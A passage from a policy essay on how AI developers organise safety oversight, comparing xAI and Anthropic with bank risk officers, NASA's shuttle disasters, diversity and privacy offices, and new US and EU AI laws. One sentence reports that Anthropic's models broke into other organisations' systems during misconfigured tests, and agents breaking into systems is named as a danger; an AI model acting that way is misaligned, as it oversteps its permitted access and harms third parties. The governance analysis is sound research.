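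On the day of the listing, Amodei promised more than the policy requires. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business pressure. Taken literally, this would restore much of the pledge that the company dropped in February. But Mowshowitz had interpreted the company's filing to investors to mean that it would bring in embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies did, but slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Employees can't use the procedure for reporting breaches of the policy to report a breach of Amodei's message.

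That day the Swedish site Techkoll reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Its article, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), is an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story. If the activated part is the threshold for automated research, the two remaining promises to delay could soon apply, and Anthropic would need an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on a model that reaches that threshold.

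### What happened to safety staff at xAI

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, lost many of its senior people early in 2026, around the time Musk's rocket company SpaceX was buying it. One of them was Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Half of xAI’s founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company*. TechCrunch's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* counted at least 11 engineers and two co-founders who announced that they were leaving within about a week.

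Two former employees told The Verge, for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, that xAI had given up on safety. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk had deliberately made the model less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship.

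Both were anonymous, and at least one had left before the latest departures, so their account is not strong evidence of how xAI was organised that February. Some other facts support it. Grok had recently produced more than a million sexualised images, including fake pictures of real women and children. In June an engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders. No court has tested the claim yet.

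xAI did once have a team for this work. Norman Mu, who led it, said when he left in February that it had produced the company's first risk management framework and its first published descriptions of its models' behaviour, and had trained several versions of Grok to be safer. A framework can stay in force after the people who wrote it have gone, but somebody still has to run the tests and act on the results. If nobody does, the company has a clear case of decoupling between its written policy and its daily work.

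Musk rejected the criticism, replying that "Everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). He had already described the departures as part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* said xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Having fewer safeguards was one way Grok could stand out from its competitors. In September xAI nevertheless joined Anthropic, OpenAI and others in a voluntary agreement with the White House that includes independent evaluations.

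### A separate team or everyone's job

Musk's position has serious arguments in its favour, whatever xAI did in practice. The engineers who train a model know how it works, choose its data and decide which behaviour to reward, so they can prevent many faults that a reviewer would only find just before launch. Ethics staff in the interview studies often heard about a product too late. A separate department can also encourage engineers to think that safety is somebody else's job. OpenAI gave its research and safety teams a single leader in July 2026, which could bring some of the same advantages.

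If a company has no separate safety department, its engineers need time for safety work and some reward for it, and somebody needs the authority to hold a product back. Otherwise, an engineer who notices just before a launch that an image generator will undress photographs of strangers has to either let the launch go ahead or argue with her manager. Her colleagues may each assume that someone else has raised the problem. When everyone is responsible, it is also hard to say afterwards who should have stopped the launch.

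A named officer cannot easily make that excuse. The officer has to approve the decision and can look at several products together. Staff know whom to tell, and a board can ask the officer why the company went ahead. It also helps if the person who judges the risk did not spend the past year building the model. Anthropic's design makes responsibility clear but gives the officer only partial independence, because the company employs the officer and can replace them.

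The two approaches can be combined, and Anthropic does this to some extent, since its specialists assess the models and some of its product engineers now do security work. Each company's best-known failure also suggests what it was missing. Musk's engineers probably did not need a specialist to tell them that Grok could make sexualised pictures of real people, but they may have needed somebody with the authority to refuse the launch. Anthropic already had an officer when its models broke into other organisations' systems, but people had set up the tests wrongly, and an engineer checking the network settings was more likely to catch that than an executive reading a Risk Report.

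## Evidence from banks, NASA and diversity offices

Musk says safety is everyone's job, while Anthropic makes one officer responsible for it. Neither his company nor Anthropic publishes the figures that would show which approach works better. Some older fields have better data. US banks report the derivatives they hold, American employers report their managers' demographics to the government, and official investigators have examined how NASA lost two space shuttles.

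### Chief risk officers and risky derivatives

A chief risk officer oversees a bank's exposure to losses. Among 157 of the largest US banks, less than 1% had one in 2000 and nearly 27% had one by 2008. Many banks created the post after a series of corporate scandals, to show regulators that they took risk seriously. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* noted at the time that the officers were gaining power just as risk management seemed to have failed across the industry.

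*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined the 157 banks' holdings of derivatives between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a borrower's ability to repay. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time, banks with a chief risk officer were "substantially more likely" to turn to the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and swaps traded outside an exchange. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. JP Morgan promoted a chief risk officer in 2002, and by 2008 its credit derivatives covered more than 20 times as much in underlying assets. But large banks in general held far more of the new derivatives after 2002, so JP Morgan's growth is weak evidence of its officer's effect.

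Pernell and colleagues suggest two ways appointing a risk expert could lead to more risk. One is how the experts saw their job. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking crises of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe. They responded by presenting themselves as able to raise profits, and promised to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", the profit a bank earns relative to the risk it takes.

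Suppose a bank's board will accept a possible loss of $100 million and its traders are risking $60 million. An officer who wants to prevent disasters will leave the other $40 million as a margin for error, but one who wants to maximise risk-adjusted returns may see it as a wasted opportunity and recommend a complex derivative that appears to earn a lot for its risk. If the models underestimate the derivative's risk, the bank can exceed its limit without knowing.

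The other mechanism, which Pernell and colleagues call "organizational licensing", affects everyone else at the bank. The name is an analogy to how people who have done something good may feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Once a bank had an executive in charge of risk, managers on the trading desks may have assumed that somebody else was watching and become less careful. A bank could address the first problem by telling its risk officer to prevent large losses and paying them accordingly, but that would not make the traders more careful. The figures on derivatives can't show which mechanism mattered more, because both would produce the same increase.

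The officers weren't assigned to banks at random, so the appointments may not have caused the risk-taking. A bank that already planned to trade more derivatives had a good reason to hire an expert first. Size could also explain part of the pattern, since the biggest banks do the most complicated trading and can afford another executive. The result for futures and forwards is evidence that these banks weren't simply trading more of everything, but they may already have planned to move into the newer products.

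In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) reduced this problem by studying banks that added a chief risk officer or risk committee because the law required it, whatever their trading plans. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on their board. Using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015, the researchers compared the change in risk at banks that had to add these functions with the change at banks that already had them. In a second test, they compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and by its average loss on the worst 5% of trading days.

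Neither the officers nor the committees had a significant effect. The first comparison gave weak evidence that officers increased risk, and the second gave none. Risk fell after the law passed, but other parts of the law, such as its stress tests, could explain that.

This result doesn't refute Pernell and colleagues, because it covers a later period and uses a different measure of risk. A bank that hires an officer only to satisfy the law may also give the officer little attention. Drexel LeBow, the business school where Daniel works, adds that the banks most likely to benefit may have had these positions already. Still, the result makes it less likely that creating the post by itself raises or lowers a bank's risk much.

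The officer's independence may matter more. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite two studies on this. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the strength and independence of banks' whole risk operations and found that banks with stronger ones had lower risk. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that bank shares performed better in 2007 and 2008 when the chief risk officer reported to the board. Selection is a difficulty here too, but in the opposite direction, because a cautious board might both strengthen its risk staff and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this.

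Many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers before the financial crisis, but they got into much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell calls this a puzzle and wonders whether the Canadian officers saw their job differently or whether chief executives and investors kept them under better control. Banks without a chief risk officer can also fail. Banking Dive points out that Silicon Valley Bank had none for much of 2022, and it collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates hurt its investments.

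### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the cold that morning had made the rubber too stiff to seal properly. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching in such cold.

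In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which draws on NASA documents and interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) found that managers had largely followed the agency's rules, rather than knowingly risking the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She also found that the engineers themselves had repeatedly judged the joints an acceptable risk over several years. She called this process the normalization of deviance, the idea that Metcalf and colleagues later applied to technology companies.

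The designers expected no hot gas to reach the rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned away about 0.05 inches of one ring. Engineers traced the damage to the putty that shielded the rings and changed how workers applied it. They later calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.09 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with damage slightly deeper than that still sealed. They also expected the second ring to hold if the first failed.

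When more erosion appeared in 1984, the engineers compared it with the limit they had calculated instead of the original expectation of no damage. They now considered damage within the limit normal, and every shuttle that returned safely seemed to confirm this. Then, in January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, they found that gas had blown past a first ring. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. In response, NASA formally restricted launches, but it waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

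The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to applying the idea of a safety margin to the eroded rings. Nobody had designed the rings to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, and the engineers could not infer from it how safe the joint was.

The new baseline also put the burden of proof on the engineers who objected. On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers could show that the worst leak had happened on the coldest flight, but gas had also leaked on a warm one. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and after a private discussion Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. If any ring damage had still counted as unacceptable, those who wanted to launch would have had to show that the seals would work in the cold. The engineer in the video-site example bore the same burden.

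Vaughan thought schedules and budgets mattered mainly because people at NASA had come to see such pressure as normal. She also described "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from seeing the whole problem. The senior officials who gave the final approval in 1986 did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The sociologist Charles Perrow criticised her for giving too much weight to culture and too little to power, since managers used their authority to overrule the engineers. His criticism fits the evening before the launch quite well, but Vaughan's account better explains why the same engineers had accepted damaged rings on earlier flights.

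### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

The Challenger commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency, and NASA set one up in 1986. On 1 February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing, which let in hot gas as the shuttle returned to Earth.

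The sequence resembled the one Vaughan had described. The shuttle's specifications prohibited debris strikes, but foam had come off on most flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Managers had begun to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. They were also trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and NASA gave some of them a screensaver that counted down to that date.

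The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003), to which Vaughan contributed, found that the safety office had not become what the earlier commission intended. The office set policy and gave advice but did not run safety work in the shuttle programme. The programme provided most of the funding for the safety staff who did that work, and the Board concluded that this weakened their independence. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests. Safety staff were present at important discussions but contributed little.

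The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on every exception to them, and judge for itself whether a shuttle was ready to fly. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies. That power matters because normalization begins when the people who need a launch also decide how serious the damage is. NASA headquarters was to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for costs or schedules. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct control over the programme's safety staff.

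NASA opened an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to make independent technical assessments. It then gave senior engineers outside the shuttle programme authority over technical standards and exceptions. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, soon routed more of this authority through NASA's field centres. When the shuttle flew again in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off its external tank, and NASA stopped flights for almost a year.

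In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch because of the foam that remained on the tank. Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He accepted that foam might damage the shuttle, but thought the crew could take refuge on the space station if it did, and the two officials did not appeal. The July flight succeeded, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, since Challenger had also returned safely from its earlier flights. He had, however, heard the objection before he decided, and everyone knew he was responsible for the decision.

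### Responsibility for diversity in 708 workplaces

Frank Dobbin, who co-wrote the bank study, had earlier worked on one with a much more encouraging result for specialists. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined how seven diversity programmes affected the share of women and black people among managers at 708 private US workplaces from 1971 to 2002. The staffing data came from the yearly counts by race, sex and type of job that medium and large employers had to send the government. The researchers also surveyed the workplaces to learn when each programme had started or ended.

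| Approach | Programmes, with the share of workplaces using each in 2002 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning responsibility | Affirmative action plans (63%), diversity committees (19%), full-time diversity staff (11%) | The broadest increases in diversity |
| Reducing managers' bias | Diversity training (39%), rating managers on diversity (19%) | Little or no improvement |
| Reducing isolation | Networking programmes (19%), mentoring (11%) | Modest changes that varied between groups |

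An affirmative action plan is a yearly assessment of the workforce with goals for hiring and promotion. Federal rules require government contractors to put somebody in charge of it. White women benefited most from the programmes overall, followed by black women, then black men. Training, the most popular programme that the government did not require, was among the least effective. However, training, manager ratings, networking and mentoring all produced better results in workplaces that had made somebody responsible for diversity.

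Kalev and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that executives who want to achieve a specialised goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. Managers already have production and financial targets to meet. If diversity is everyone's responsibility and nobody's main job, they will tend to put it aside and continue as before, which is a form of decoupling. Musk's arrangement at xAI, as he describes it, has this weakness.

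The result for manager ratings is relevant to ethics owners, who often wanted annual personnel reviews to include a measure of ethics. Rating managers on diversity shows them that it matters, but doesn't make anyone responsible for finding the obstacles or following up on promises. An ethics score might be equally ineffective unless somebody was responsible for checking the basis for it.

The researchers compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, so fixed features such as industry and location can't explain the results. They also accounted for things that changed, including a workplace's size, lawsuits against it and the diversity of its top management. This gives much stronger evidence than comparing companies that have diversity staff with companies that don't. As with the banks, though, there could be another explanation, because a new chief executive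 who cared about diversity might appoint a diversity manager and promote more women in the same year.

The study counted every job above first-line supervisor as management, so it can't show whether anyone reached the executive ranks. Over the three decades, black women's share of management jobs in the average workplace rose only from 0.4% to 2%, and black men's from 1% to 3.1%. The study recorded whether a workplace had diversity staff but not how much money or power they had, so it can't show how much of either they needed.

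### Authority, budget and accountability

Appointing a specialist seems to have helped in one of Dobbin's studies and made matters worse in the other. One likely reason is that the diversity staff were pursuing the goal the researchers measured, whereas many chief risk officers wanted to use risk profitably. Organisational licensing could have affected diversity too, since managers might have left the whole subject to the new specialist, but on average the specialists' work more than made up for any such effect. An ethics team's instructions may therefore matter as much as its existence. A company that asks its reviewers to help products launch responsibly may get more launches, just as banks that wanted better risk-adjusted returns got more derivatives.

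NASA provides the most useful evidence on reviewers' authority. The power to refuse a launch is of little use if the reviewer has already agreed that the fault is normal, so the Board wanted independent people to classify anomalies as well as approve flights. The equivalent at a software company would be a reviewer who decides what counts as a serious test failure and can't lose that power when a deadline approaches. Google's reviewers lost a similar power when the company called Bard an experiment.

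The effect of funding is harder to isolate. The Board inferred from documents and interviews that depending on the shuttle programme for money weakened the safety staff, but nobody could test this by repeating Columbia's flight with separately funded staff. The inference is plausible because the managers whom the staff might have to contradict also paid for their work. An ethics team funded by a product division has the same problem. Funding from headquarters wouldn't completely remove it, since the chief executive also wants products to launch.

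Accountability was strongest where outsiders could measure the result. Employers in the diversity study had to report their workforce's make-up every year, so a diversity manager could point to a figure that the government would also see. Ethics staff at software companies seldom have such a figure, and few laws require their employers to publish one. Promoting a woman to manager also doesn't usually delay a launch or reduce the time people spend on a website, so companies probably resist a diversity manager less than an ethics reviewer whose requests would do either.

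A bank's bad trades can bankrupt it, so its shareholders have some reason to want a risk officer who says no, even though taxpayers and customers may bear part of the loss. By contrast, much of the harm from a software product falls on people outside the company. Banks can also state their risks in dollars and compare them with a limit, while a reviewer worried about unfair recommendations often has no agreed limit to cite. These differences suggest that an ethics officer would find it harder than a chief risk officer to restrain the business, though the ethics officer would also have no similar way to take on more risk in search of profit.

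NASA was a public agency with no competing shuttle, yet schedules still influenced its judgement, so removing commercial competition would not by itself protect reviewers. NASA launched only a few shuttles a year, could examine the recovered boosters after each flight, and faced a public investigation when a crew died. A software company may change its product every day and affect millions of people slightly, without any single event that forces it to stop. It can also withdraw a faulty feature within hours, whereas NASA could not recall a shuttle after launch. Being able to withdraw a feature limits the harm from a mistaken release if somebody is watching for it, but it also gives managers an easy reason to release first and fix faults later.

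## Laws that require internal review

The Dodd-Frank Act required large US banks to appoint a chief risk officer, and the appointments had no measurable effect on the banks' risk. Lawmakers have since begun to tell AI developers how to organise their safety work. Privacy law is the closest precedent. Many companies have had a chief privacy officer for two decades or more, and researchers disagree about how much difference these officers have made.

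### Two accounts of privacy officers

For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2011) interviewed US chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders. It was the first extended study of how American companies managed privacy since 1994. Bamberger and Mulligan accepted the usual criticism that US privacy law was weak, incomplete and confusing, but found that uncertainty about the law had helped make these officers influential.

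The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, a phrase that doesn't specify what a company may do with personal data. What counted as acceptable kept changing as the agency brought more cases and as campaigners and journalists publicised abuses. Product teams therefore couldn't use a checklist to predict what the FTC would object to the following year. Executives had a reason to consult a privacy officer early, because one who followed regulators, campaigners and customers could make an informed guess.

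Bamberger and Mulligan argue that these pressures widened a debate that had been mostly about procedure to include substance. Suppose a shop's app records where its customers go. Under a procedural approach, the shop checks that its privacy policy mentions location data and that customers clicked "agree". A substantive approach considers whether customers would be shocked to learn that the shop knows about their visits to a clinic.

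The two researchers later extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. They told the law professor Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers at the same firms, as well as regulators. According to the publisher's summary of their book, *Privacy on the Ground*, companies in the more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, tended to focus on compliance processes and did less to build privacy into their business. The countries differ in many ways besides their privacy rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

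Ari Waldman, another law professor, reached a much gloomier conclusion. For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software. He also watched product demonstrations and webinars and read the industry's literature. His book *Industry Unbound* draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation.

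Waldman found that training sessions, audits and paper trails were taking the place of real protection. In the shop's case, an engineer might fill in a privacy impact assessment that lists the location data, gives a lawful reason for collecting it and describes how the company will store it. Everything in the form could be true, and the app would still record the visits to the clinic. In an earlier article, Waldman (2018) argued that engineers have to make privacy a priority because they do the design work.

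Waldman doesn't blame the privacy staff. In an interview on the blog TeachPrivacy, he said the problem was that they "exist within corporate structures that co-opt them". Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), replied that it was "a false conclusion" to say that assessments weren't working. Companies were still setting up their new procedures at the time, so Waldman may have studied some of them when their work was at its weakest.

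The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan's first study relied on leading privacy officers, who knew how much access they had to executives but may have overrated their effect on products. Waldman also interviewed engineers, who were better placed to know whether anyone had changed their designs. Much of his research took place as companies prepared for detailed new laws in Europe and California, and Bamberger and Mulligan had themselves associated detailed rules with paperwork. Neither account compares similar products with and without a privacy review, so both are better evidence of how companies work than of how much privacy customers gained.

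The remaining disagreement is about how vague laws affect companies. A vague law makes a company cautious if a regulator may later reject the company's interpretation, but it lets the company decide what the law means if the regulator accepts whatever the company has set up.

### How a company's procedures become proof of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity holds that the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. She developed it from US employment law, which banned discrimination without specifying what a fair employer had to do. Employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. Personnel managers and company lawyers came to treat these as signs of compliance, and eventually judges did too.

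*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory of legal endogeneity on 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' internal structures, such as complaints procedures, and sometimes treated their presence as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. If a woman says that her manager harassed her, for example, her employer may point to its complaints procedure. Under legal endogeneity, the court is satisfied that the procedure exists and does not ask whether it helped the people who used it.

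This goes beyond decoupling, because a company whose procedures have little effect on its behaviour can also use them as a legal defence. Waldman applies the theory to privacy, citing, for example, FTC settlements that require a company's encryption to meet "industry standards", which the industry largely sets for itself.

Courts need some way to judge an organisation without examining every decision it has made, and a working procedure is reasonable evidence of care. Waldman's critics also complain that he leaves unclear what standard privacy staff should meet instead. Judges don't always defer to such procedures. US federal courts have very rarely lowered an organisation's fine for having an effective compliance programme, though the organisations being sentenced had already broken the law, so judges had good reason to doubt their programmes. The FTC's 2019 order on Facebook guards against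 deference by barring the outside assessor from relying mainly on what managers say.

### What AI rules require inside a company

An AI rule can require a company to create a role, produce a document or have someone check its work, and it can protect people who speak up.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Role | Protection for staff | Document | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
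| EU Code of Practice | Optional way to comply with a law that the EU has been able to enforce since August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by outside evaluators in many cases and by the EU |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | None added | Yes | No audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Not directly | Yes | Yes | Annual audit |
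| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes | No | No | Yes, by an auditor or evaluator |

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can follow the Code of Practice or show in another way that they comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). The EU's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling a model, began in August 2026.

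The Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written for developers of the most advanced models, has the most detailed rules on internal roles. A company that signs it must assign four responsibilities: overseeing how severe risks are handled, managing those risks, monitoring how well they are managed, and providing assurance that the whole system is adequate. A board committee might handle oversight, the executives who run research and products might manage the risks, a chief risk officer might monitor that work, and an internal auditor might provide the assurance.

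One way to satisfy this part of the Code is to give the monitoring to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development. In July 2026, OpenAI decided to put safety and research under one vice-president, which would fit badly with this approach unless another executive does the monitoring.

Signatories must also give the people with these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, complained that it could not get enough chips. But "appropriate" does not specify an amount, so a team would still have to argue about how much it needed.

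Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the three state laws share a template. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The laws address catastrophic risk, which California and Illinois define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They offer no help to an engineer who finds that a video site recommends speakers of a minority dialect too rarely.

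California's law mainly requires documents. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and how it approaches "internal governance practices". The law doesn't require an officer, a committee or a budget. A company could probably comply by stating that its chief executive makes every release decision after reading a summary of the tests.

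A written framework can still help a reviewer, because if it requires a review before each release, an executive who skips the review breaks the law as well as company policy. But the developer may rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer also has a reason to word the framework vaguely, since a vague commitment is hard to break. Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, for example, names no decision-making body, so it would be difficult to violate on that point.

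California also protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to the public, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. Developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and inform directors and officers about the reports at least every quarter.

The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a product engineer who happens to discover a danger. It applies to reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. An employee who reported the same concern to an outside research group would have to rely on other laws. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers was largely about this kind of outside contact.

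Lawmakers had considered a stronger bill. One version included annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law does not. According to a later California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As in California, large developers must publish and follow a framework, but they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. The Act adds no whistleblower protections, although New York's general employment law already covers some reports of public danger. The only new body it creates is a state office within the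 Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. If the office uses that power actively, developers may face the kind of uncertainty that made privacy officers useful to American companies.

Illinois goes furthest in checking a company's work. From 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

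The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. An auditor could therefore record that a head of safety learned of a launch two days beforehand, or had no power to delay it. When accountants checked the defence industry's ethics programmes, they did not judge the programmes' quality in their formal opinions, so Illinois is asking for considerably more.

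Even this audit mainly checks procedure. For example, a framework might allow a release if the company's experts think the model gives "no significant help" to someone making a biological weapon. The auditor can find out whether the company consulted the experts and whether managers read their answer. But the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether "no significant help" was a sensible standard or whether the model was safe enough to release.

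The law could also allow the process Edelman described. Auditors are to follow generally accepted standards and "best practices", and developers must explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. AI auditing is new, so the first such practices will probably come from developers and the firms they pay. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia says his state is considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade association representing companies that would face these audits, says lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure. His point is sound despite that interest, because an auditor without an agreed standard will tend to adopt the client's.

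### The White House accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

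On paper, the accord requires more internal structure than any of the three state laws. To keep its word, xAI would need the kind of team that former employees say it no longer has. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, much as President Reagan's commission had suggested for defence contractors in 1986. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the agreement neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, so they will help define what counts as compliance.

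A company's public promise can later gain some legal force. The FTC built much of its authority over privacy by treating companies' broken promises to customers as deception, and it could try the same with a developer that advertised an audit it never had. California already bans materially false statements about how a large developer follows its own framework, and Illinois' law will do the same once it takes effect.

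Congress could still override the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

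President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC said on the same panel as Fiefia and Schruers that he didn't expect a federal bill to become law within a year. Illinois' audits therefore look likely to begin as planned unless a court blocks them.

### Why a required review may not delay a launch

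In the earlier example, a four-week delay prevents $80 million of expected harm but costs the company $40 million in sales. The company bears 10% of the harm, so waiting saves it only $8 million. If a new liability rule raised its share to 50%, waiting would save it $40 million, as much as it would lose in sales.

Requiring a review doesn't change these numbers. The reviewers may correctly report that four more weeks would cut the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. The executive reads the report, as the law requires, but the company is still $32 million better off if it launches now. A review changes the decision when it reveals a danger the company didn't know about and the company would bear enough of the harm to make waiting worthwhile.

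The written record can raise or lower the company's share of the harm. If victims' lawyers obtain a report in which reviewers asked for four more weeks, a court may award more in damages. If the court treats the review as proof of reasonable care, as Edelman's theory would predict, the company's share might fall from 10% to 5%. Waiting would then save the company only $4 million, so the compulsory review would have made the early launch more attractive.

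A fine for breaking the company's own framework deters a launch only if it is large enough. Suppose the framework promised not to launch at a 5% risk. Even if California were certain to impose its maximum penalty of $1 million, waiting would save the company $9 million, still far below $40 million. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, so the comparison would change little there.

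The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the limit is $1.2 billion. A 3% chance of paying that much has an expected cost of $36 million, which together with the $8 million makes waiting cheaper. This holds only if the EU is willing to impose a fine near the limit and the company's lawyers believe that it is.

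## Whether the lessons apply to safety review of advanced AI

Most research on ethics and responsible AI teams is about staff who look for problems such as biased recommendations or careless use of personal data. Safety reviewers at frontier developers look for different dangers, such as a model that helps with biological weapons or agents that break into another company's systems. Many of these reviewers also have written thresholds to cite and executives who share their worries. Findings about ethics teams may therefore not apply to them.

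### Delay, reorganisation and rivals

The main reason to expect similar results is that a frontier developer loses sales when it delays a product, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier developers, argues that managers probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety. It adds that many of these companies are start-ups running at enormous losses. A company using up its cash has another reason to avoid delays.

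Safety staff also work for executives who can reorganise them, as OpenAI and Google did in the summer of 2026. And they work to a fast schedule. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Four more weeks of testing would take up about a quarter of the time between releases.

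*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods. It therefore recommends stronger incentives and accountability alongside more research.

### Ethics suppression at four companies

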